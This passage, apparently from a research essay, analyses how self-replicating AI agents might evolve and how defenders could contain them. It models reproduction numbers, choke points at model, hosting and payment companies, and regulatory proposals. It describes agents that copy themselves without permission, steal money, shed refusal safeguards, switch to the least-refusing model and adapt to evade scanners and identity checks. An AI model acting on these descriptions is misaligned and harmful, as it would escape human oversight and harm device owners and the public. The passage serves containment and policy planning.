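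The mixture could change more abruptly than either. If all the carriers read their choice of model from a shared settings file, switching that file to a newly released model would make every copy more capable overnight. Guan and colleagues' worm, whose copies on weak machines sent queries to models on stronger ones, shows that people can already build such an arrangement. The arrangement also makes the harm hard to predict from the copies themselves, since the text files on a seized device might look the same before and after the switch.

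A small program can still do serious damage. Slammer contained no code for harming anyone, but its traffic knocked out thousands of Bank of America's cash machines and disrupted an emergency call center near Seattle. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that a large enough population could do serious harm with "low-tech" crimes such as ransomware and blackmail. Two million agents that each stole a dollar a day would take $730 million a year, which is in the same range as the email fraud in METR's estimate. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots that evolve could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, and that robots with little individual intelligence might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

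These harms differ in kind from those of a capable population, even where the totals match. People can replace stolen money and clean infected devices. Agents that used the same $730 million to train a stronger successor, or to help someone build a weapon, could do irreversible damage. An outbreak of simple agents might even help by alerting governments before anything worse appeared. But it could also keep security teams busy with a million trivial infections while a capable lineage grew among them.

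### Which safeguards selection would remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an agent that refuses to break into a computer makes fewer copies of itself. One of the Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested refused in 62% of runs. A variant that refused that often would make 38% as many copies as an otherwise identical one that never refused. If one agent in a thousand never refused, the rest refused at that rate, and every agent lasted for a single round of copying, the non-refusing type would make up half the population after about seven rounds.

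Selection would have no such effect on safeguards that don't interfere with spreading. A model that won't explain how to make nerve gas copies itself just as well as one that will. In a weight-based replicator, exact copying could preserve that refusal indefinitely. But people publish versions of open-weight models with most refusals removed, so an agent that switched to one of these to hack more freely would lose the other safeguards too. Safeguards in a text-file agent's instructions could fade as agents rewrote the instructions.

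A reader's comment on Boudry's essay suggests that domestication might last longer than this. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. AI agents might likewise stay polite and fairly helpful for many generations. But friendliness doesn't make a dog less able to breed, whereas an agent that won't copy itself without permission leaves no descendants in the wild.

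How much the loss of safeguards matters depends on which abilities remain. A minimal replicator that had moved to a tiny model would refuse nothing, but it would also have very little knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. A capable agent would lose its safeguards but keep its knowledge. For carriers, selection can strip the cautions from their text files without weakening the model they call. If that model belongs to a commercial company, it would still refuse some requests, because the agents can't alter its weights. The agents would then do best by calling whichever capable model refused least.

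### Why a rare lineage could matter most

Selection determines which variants are common, but the worst harm may depend on the most capable variant, even if it is rare. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Such an agent might do as North Korea has done and steal billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, then use the money to run more copies of itself in scattered data centers.

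A capable lineage could do this even while selection was eliminating it. Suppose a population of 1,000 capable agents shrinks by 5% every day because minimal agents take their resources. The last one disappears after about four and a half months. By then the lineage has done 20,000 agent-days of work, equivalent to one agent running continuously for about 55 years. A forecast that minimal agents will win in the long run is therefore little reassurance if the capable ones need only a few months to do something irreversible.

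Rarity limits what a lineage can do, because a few agents have fewer machines and less money, and a single raid or mistake can end them. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes an AI much more capable than most of those researchers have watched copy themselves, and as Air and colleagues point out, the most capable models may need specialized hardware, which is harder to obtain and hide. A lineage would have a better chance of lasting if it made itself useful to simpler agents, for example by finding security weaknesses that they also exploited, as the Black Queen hypothesis predicts for organisms.

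Rare agents are also easy to overlook. If one copy in 10,000 belonged to a capable lineage, investigators who examined 1,000 randomly chosen copies would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, they would need to examine about 30,000. In practice the odds would be worse, because the copies defenders catch are mostly those that hide badly.

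## How containment priorities depend on the answer

Defenders can end an outbreak of AI agents without finding every copy, as long as copies disappear faster than new ones appear. Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI agents, the equivalent is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it disappears. A population grows if this number is above 1 and eventually dies out if it stays below 1.

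### Getting below 1

An agent that tries to break into 20 devices a day and succeeds 2% of the time makes 0.4 copies a day. If each copy lasts ten days on average, the agent's reproduction number is 4. Defenders could patch half of the devices it can break into, or clean infected devices after four days instead of ten.

| Measures | New copies per day | Days before removal | Reproduction number |
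|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Patching | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Faster cleaning | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

Only the combination makes the population shrink, and it shrinks slowly. A population of 1,000 copies would make about 4,000 more before the last one disappeared, and any of these could be a variant that spreads better. A variant that made 50% more copies would have a reproduction number of 1.2 and could restart the outbreak, although most such variants would die out by chance while they were still rare. If defenders cut the population's reproduction number to 0.4, the 1,000 copies would make only about 670 more, and the same variant would reach only 0.6. It is therefore worth pushing the reproduction number well below 1, not just under it.

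Patching lasts, whereas faster cleaning works only while defenders keep it up. If they went back to their earlier pace once the outbreak seemed over, the reproduction number would return to 2, and a few surviving copies could restart the outbreak.

Guan and colleagues point out that patching works less well against AI agents than against worms that spread by a fixed method. If an AI agent makes a quarter of its copies through one flaw, patching that flaw everywhere lowers its reproduction number by at most a quarter.

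A slower-growing variant can be harder to eradicate. In the growth formula's original example, the small variant grows faster, but the large variant has a higher reproduction number, 5 rather than 4, because large agents last longer. Defenders would have to prevent more than 80% of the large agents' copying to make their population shrink, and more than 75% of the small agents' copying to shrink theirs. Delay matters more with the small agents, whose numbers grow about eightfold in two weeks, compared with threefold for the large ones.

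### What each kind of replicator depends on

| Replicator | What it needs | Who can act | What remains if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-file agent | a strong model, a server, a way to pay | model companies, hosting companies, payment services | whichever of the three still works |
| Small weight-based agent | insecure devices, downloadable weights | device makers, internet providers, model libraries | owners cleaning or discarding devices |
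| Capable weight-based agent | data-center chips, a steady income | cloud companies, banks, AI developers | police seizing servers country by country |

The company that runs a text-file agent's model is in the best position to stop it. The company receives the agent's instructions with every request, so once it knows a phrase unique to one lineage, it can find every copy that still uses that phrase. Discovering a new lineage is harder. Hosting companies don't see the instructions, but they can look for customers who use throwaway email addresses, rent several servers in a row and copy the same files to each. Operators of fake-review bots do this too, so this behavior is only weak evidence of a self-replicating agent.

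Payment services can use a different clue, the age of a cryptocurrency wallet. Because a wallet takes seconds to create but can't be backdated, a service could limit what new wallets can buy, at least until agents began to steal or buy old ones.

Several mediocre checks can be enough to contain an agent if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a reproduction number of 4, and the model company, the hosting company and the payment service each stop 40% of new copies. If their checks are independent, about 22% of copies get past all three, which lowers the reproduction number to 0.86, so the population shrinks. But if all three companies look for throwaway email addresses, they will stop mostly the same copies, and the number could be as high as 2.4.

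Text-file agents currently depend on a few model companies. Forum writers see this as an opportunity for containment that will shrink as the agents diversify and move to open-weight models.

Small weight-based agents have no such central weak point, which is why Zhou and Freeman expect them to be hard to shut down. Manufacturers could give each device its own password and update it automatically, but this would not protect the off-brand TV boxes people already own. Internet providers can act sooner by detecting a device that is trying to connect to thousands of others and cutting it off, even if its owner never notices a problem.

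Blocking downloads of model weights from public libraries would barely slow the replication of a small agent, because it could send its weights from a machine where it already runs, and the transfer takes up little of the time needed to make a copy. Blocking downloads might do more to keep agents from switching to newer and better models.

Cloud companies could look for capable agents by checking for customers who run large models without any apparent business. AI developers can also make it harder for the weights to leave their machines. If a developer limited outgoing data from the machines that hold its weights to 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte would take 100 days. The limit is useless once the weights are public. Banks can freeze an agent's income, but an agent with a month's savings could keep running for another month.

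These measures overlap very little. If selection favors minimal agents, monitoring data centers will miss most of the population, and if it favors capable ones, safer TV boxes won't help much. In a mixed population, defenders should look first for whatever the copies share. If 1,000 simple copies send their questions to 20 machines that run capable models, as in a larger version of Guan and colleagues' worm, taking those 20 offline would disable all 1,000 copies until they found a replacement.

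### How countermeasures select

Any measure that removes some variants more often than others also changes the makeup of the population. Suppose 100 copies out of 10,000 are invisible to a security scanner. A scan that removes 99% of the visible copies leaves 99 of them, so about half of the survivors are invisible. A second scan leaves about one visible copy and 100 invisible ones, so further scans would find almost nothing even though about 100 copies remain.

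Which agents selection favors depends on how defenders find or block them. Scanners that look for known files favor agents that change their files, which takes little capability. Closing easy methods of attack one by one eventually favors agents that can find harder ones. Identity checks favor agents that can deceive a company or persuade a person to sign up on their behalf. Even if defenders delete all variants at the same rate, the populations that copy themselves slowly shrink first.

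Defenders could keep one detection method secret and use it only to count copies. Because they would never use it to remove copies, selection would not favor variants that evade it, and the count would stay reasonably accurate as agents adapted to other defenses. The drawback is that defenders would have to leave some copies they know about alone.

### Marek's disease in vaccinated chickens

Partial protection can also let more harmful strains persist. The best-studied example is Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes tumors in chickens. Until the 1950s, it mostly caused mild paralysis and killed few birds, but some modern strains can kill every unvaccinated chicken they infect. Since 1970, farmers have used "leaky" vaccines, which protect birds from illness but not from catching the virus and passing it on.

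In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) tested whether vaccination helps viral strains spread when they would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to do so. They infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chicks with five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them in ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus at any given time but lived much longer. Over its lifetime, a vaccinated bird shed less of the mildest strain than an unvaccinated one, but several orders of magnitude more of the deadliest.

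Next, Read and colleagues housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died without infecting any of their companions. Vaccination kept birds with the same strains alive for 30 days or more, which let them spread the virus to all their companions, and those companions died.

A small difference in deadliness also mattered. A third strain took six days longer to kill all the unvaccinated birds, long enough for them to shed about 100 times as much virus and infect every companion.

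On modern farms, most birds are vaccinated and hatch from vaccinated hens. When Read and colleagues tested such birds, the deadliest strain still infected all the companion birds, and vaccinated companions stayed infectious about two weeks longer than unvaccinated ones. The strain could therefore keep circulating in vaccinated flocks.

Read and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that vaccines made the virus deadlier in the first place. According to *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution*, the disease had already become much worse in the early 1960s, when farmers began keeping large flocks in crowded buildings. *Livestock disease resilience* concludes that transmission studies have not directly shown that vaccines drive the virus to become deadlier. There is even evidence of an opposite effect. In *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts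 can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds, probably because they received a smaller dose.

Bull and Antia (2022) add in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* that the original theory depended heavily on one particular trade-off between transmission, death and recovery. The vaccines have also greatly reduced losses from the disease, so Read and colleagues suggest adding measures that block transmission, such as better hygiene, rather than giving the vaccines up.

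### Leaky protection for computers

The equivalent for computers would be protection that hides an infection's symptoms without stopping its spread. Consider an agent that makes 0.5 copies a day but slows its device so much that the owner resets it after one day. The agent's reproduction number is 0.5, so it dies out. A less demanding agent that makes 0.1 copies a day for 30 days has a reproduction number of 3.

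Suppose a software update halves the copying rate of both agents and keeps infected devices running smoothly. The restrained agent's number falls to 1.5. The greedy agent now lasts 20 days and makes 0.25 copies a day, so its number rises to 5. It becomes the more common agent, and it can still ruin any device that lacks the update.

This can happen only if the harm an agent does leads to its removal, and the harm from theft often doesn't. Unlike a virus, an agent could also check which protection a device has and decide how greedy to be.

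The remedy carries over more easily to AI agents. A vaccine that prevented transmission would make every vaccinated bird a dead end for the virus, as *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains. Closing the login that an AI agent uses, or blocking an infected device's outgoing connections, would similarly stop the agent from spreading. Defenders who have to choose should put these measures before ones that only reduce the harm an infection does.

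### Rules for AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want people to keep control over how AI systems reproduce, before an ecosystem scenario develops. As Rana and Singh describe the proposals, regulators would control replication and heredity, and reshape selection. Controlling heredity means treating fine-tuned versions, merged models and adapters as genetic material.

Rana and Singh object that regulators can't apply such controls until they can tell which systems need them. Existing rules look mainly at what a model is for, what it can do and how people oversee it. A system could pass on all these points and still be able to evolve. They therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine five properties:

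- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next
- whether anything produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether rewards, market success or evading removal favor some variants over others
- whether the system can reach browsers, cloud servers, robots or other parts of the outside world

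Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. Before release, an agent would have to meet fixed conditions. It could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, and someone independent would log its riskiest actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke. Developers would also have to pass preplanned shutdown tests to check that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations.

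The assessment applies equally to simple and capable replicators because it tests whether a system can become a lineage, not how capable it is. But many ordinary agents already have most of the five properties. An OpenClaw agent keeps its memories in files, can edit its own instructions and can use a browser, and anyone can start another one. So assessors would need to measure how strongly a system has each property. They could, for example, place it in an isolated network and estimate its reproduction number. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.9 are both below 1, but at 0.9 a small improvement in the system or a small error in the estimate could mean the true number is above 1.

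These rules would reach only developers who follow them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their systems. Neither could do much about an agent that a hobbyist assembled from public files and that now runs on other people's TV boxes. Investigators who seized a copy could still compare it with lineage records to find out which published model or adapter it came from and what had changed since.

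### Responding to an outbreak across the internet

Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that researchers have done far less work on what to do after losing control of an AI than on preventing it. He divides what to do afterward into response, which means containing and neutralizing the AI, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident does not become a catastrophe. If selection favors minimal agents, resilience may matter more, because some of them would probably linger for years, as the Slammer worm did. A quick response matters more if selection favors capable agents, since a few of them could do irreversible damage.

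RAND, an American research organization, rehearsed such a crisis in an exercise described in its paper *Infinite Potential*. Participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. About a week into the attack, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for no known reason. Above all, participants needed to establish who or what was behind the attack. A week of uncertainty would be damaging, since a population that doubles every three days grows fivefold in that time. A few capable agents could also be mistaken for a criminal gang or a foreign government.

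*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three last resorts. Governments could shut down the global internet, destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, or deploy specialized AI tools to hunt the rogue AI. Each option might fail and carries a considerable risk of collateral damage. They are meant for a widely distributed AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, so a population of agents that commit only petty theft would not justify the first two.

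An internet shutdown would disable text-file agents that call a distant model, but only while it lasted. Capable agents inside a large data center might keep working over its internal network. Agents with their weights on disk could resume spreading as soon as the connection came back. Even if people used the time to clean 99.9% of two million infected devices, the remaining 2,000 copies could rebuild the population in a month if they doubled every three days. The shutdown would help in the long run only if people also fixed the weaknesses that let the agents in.

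AI tools that hunt other agents would be more selective. It would be a mistake to let them copy themselves as their targets do, because a hunter that spends resources on hunting would tend to lose to a variant that spends them all on copying. Over time, the self-spreading "immune system" that some forum writers have suggested could become another infection. It would be safer to have people start each hunter and give it a signed certificate that soon expires, so that model and hosting companies can tell it from a rogue agent.

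Much of this has to be in place beforehand. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers adopt secure-by-design principles, which means building security into products from the start. That would help most against replicators that run on cheap devices.

### Eradicating weak replicators or keeping them as a warning

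Some forum writers would welcome a few clumsy replicators. Seeing agents steal small sums and copy themselves badly might convince the public that AI can act on its own, while the damage was still small. Defenders would gain practice before more competent replicators appeared. Weak replicators might also use up the easiest money and the least secure devices, leaving less for later ones. One writer went further and thought defenses should be weak at first, so that public alarm would match the danger.

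The reply in the same debate was that an outbreak would be a weak warning if people could have prevented it and chose not to, because skeptics would blame the missing defenses and not the AI. The writer who had made the suggestion partly agreed, but added that defenses might well be poor anyway and that this failure would itself be informative.

Evolution gives a stronger reason to act early. A tolerated population of 10,000 agents that each last ten days would make 365,000 copies a year. If one copy in a million had a change that let it escape current defenses, the chance that at least one would appear within a year would be about 31%. If defenders instead ended the outbreak after 1,000 copies, the chance would be 0.1%. The real rate of such changes is unknown, and they could be much more common if agents redesign their copies.

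Weak replicators would also be poor protection against strong ones. They might take the unguarded TV boxes, but a capable agent that rents servers doesn't need those. If it did need them, it could probably remove the weaker agents, as Mirai removed rival malware.

Defenders can get most of the benefits of a warning without leaving the agents alone. Investigators can save copies, study them on isolated networks and publish what the agents stole and how they spread. Governments can then practice against the saved copies as often as they like. Some minimal agents on forgotten devices may still be impossible to eradicate. In that case, defenders would do better to keep those agents' numbers low with little effort and concentrate on looking for capable lineages.
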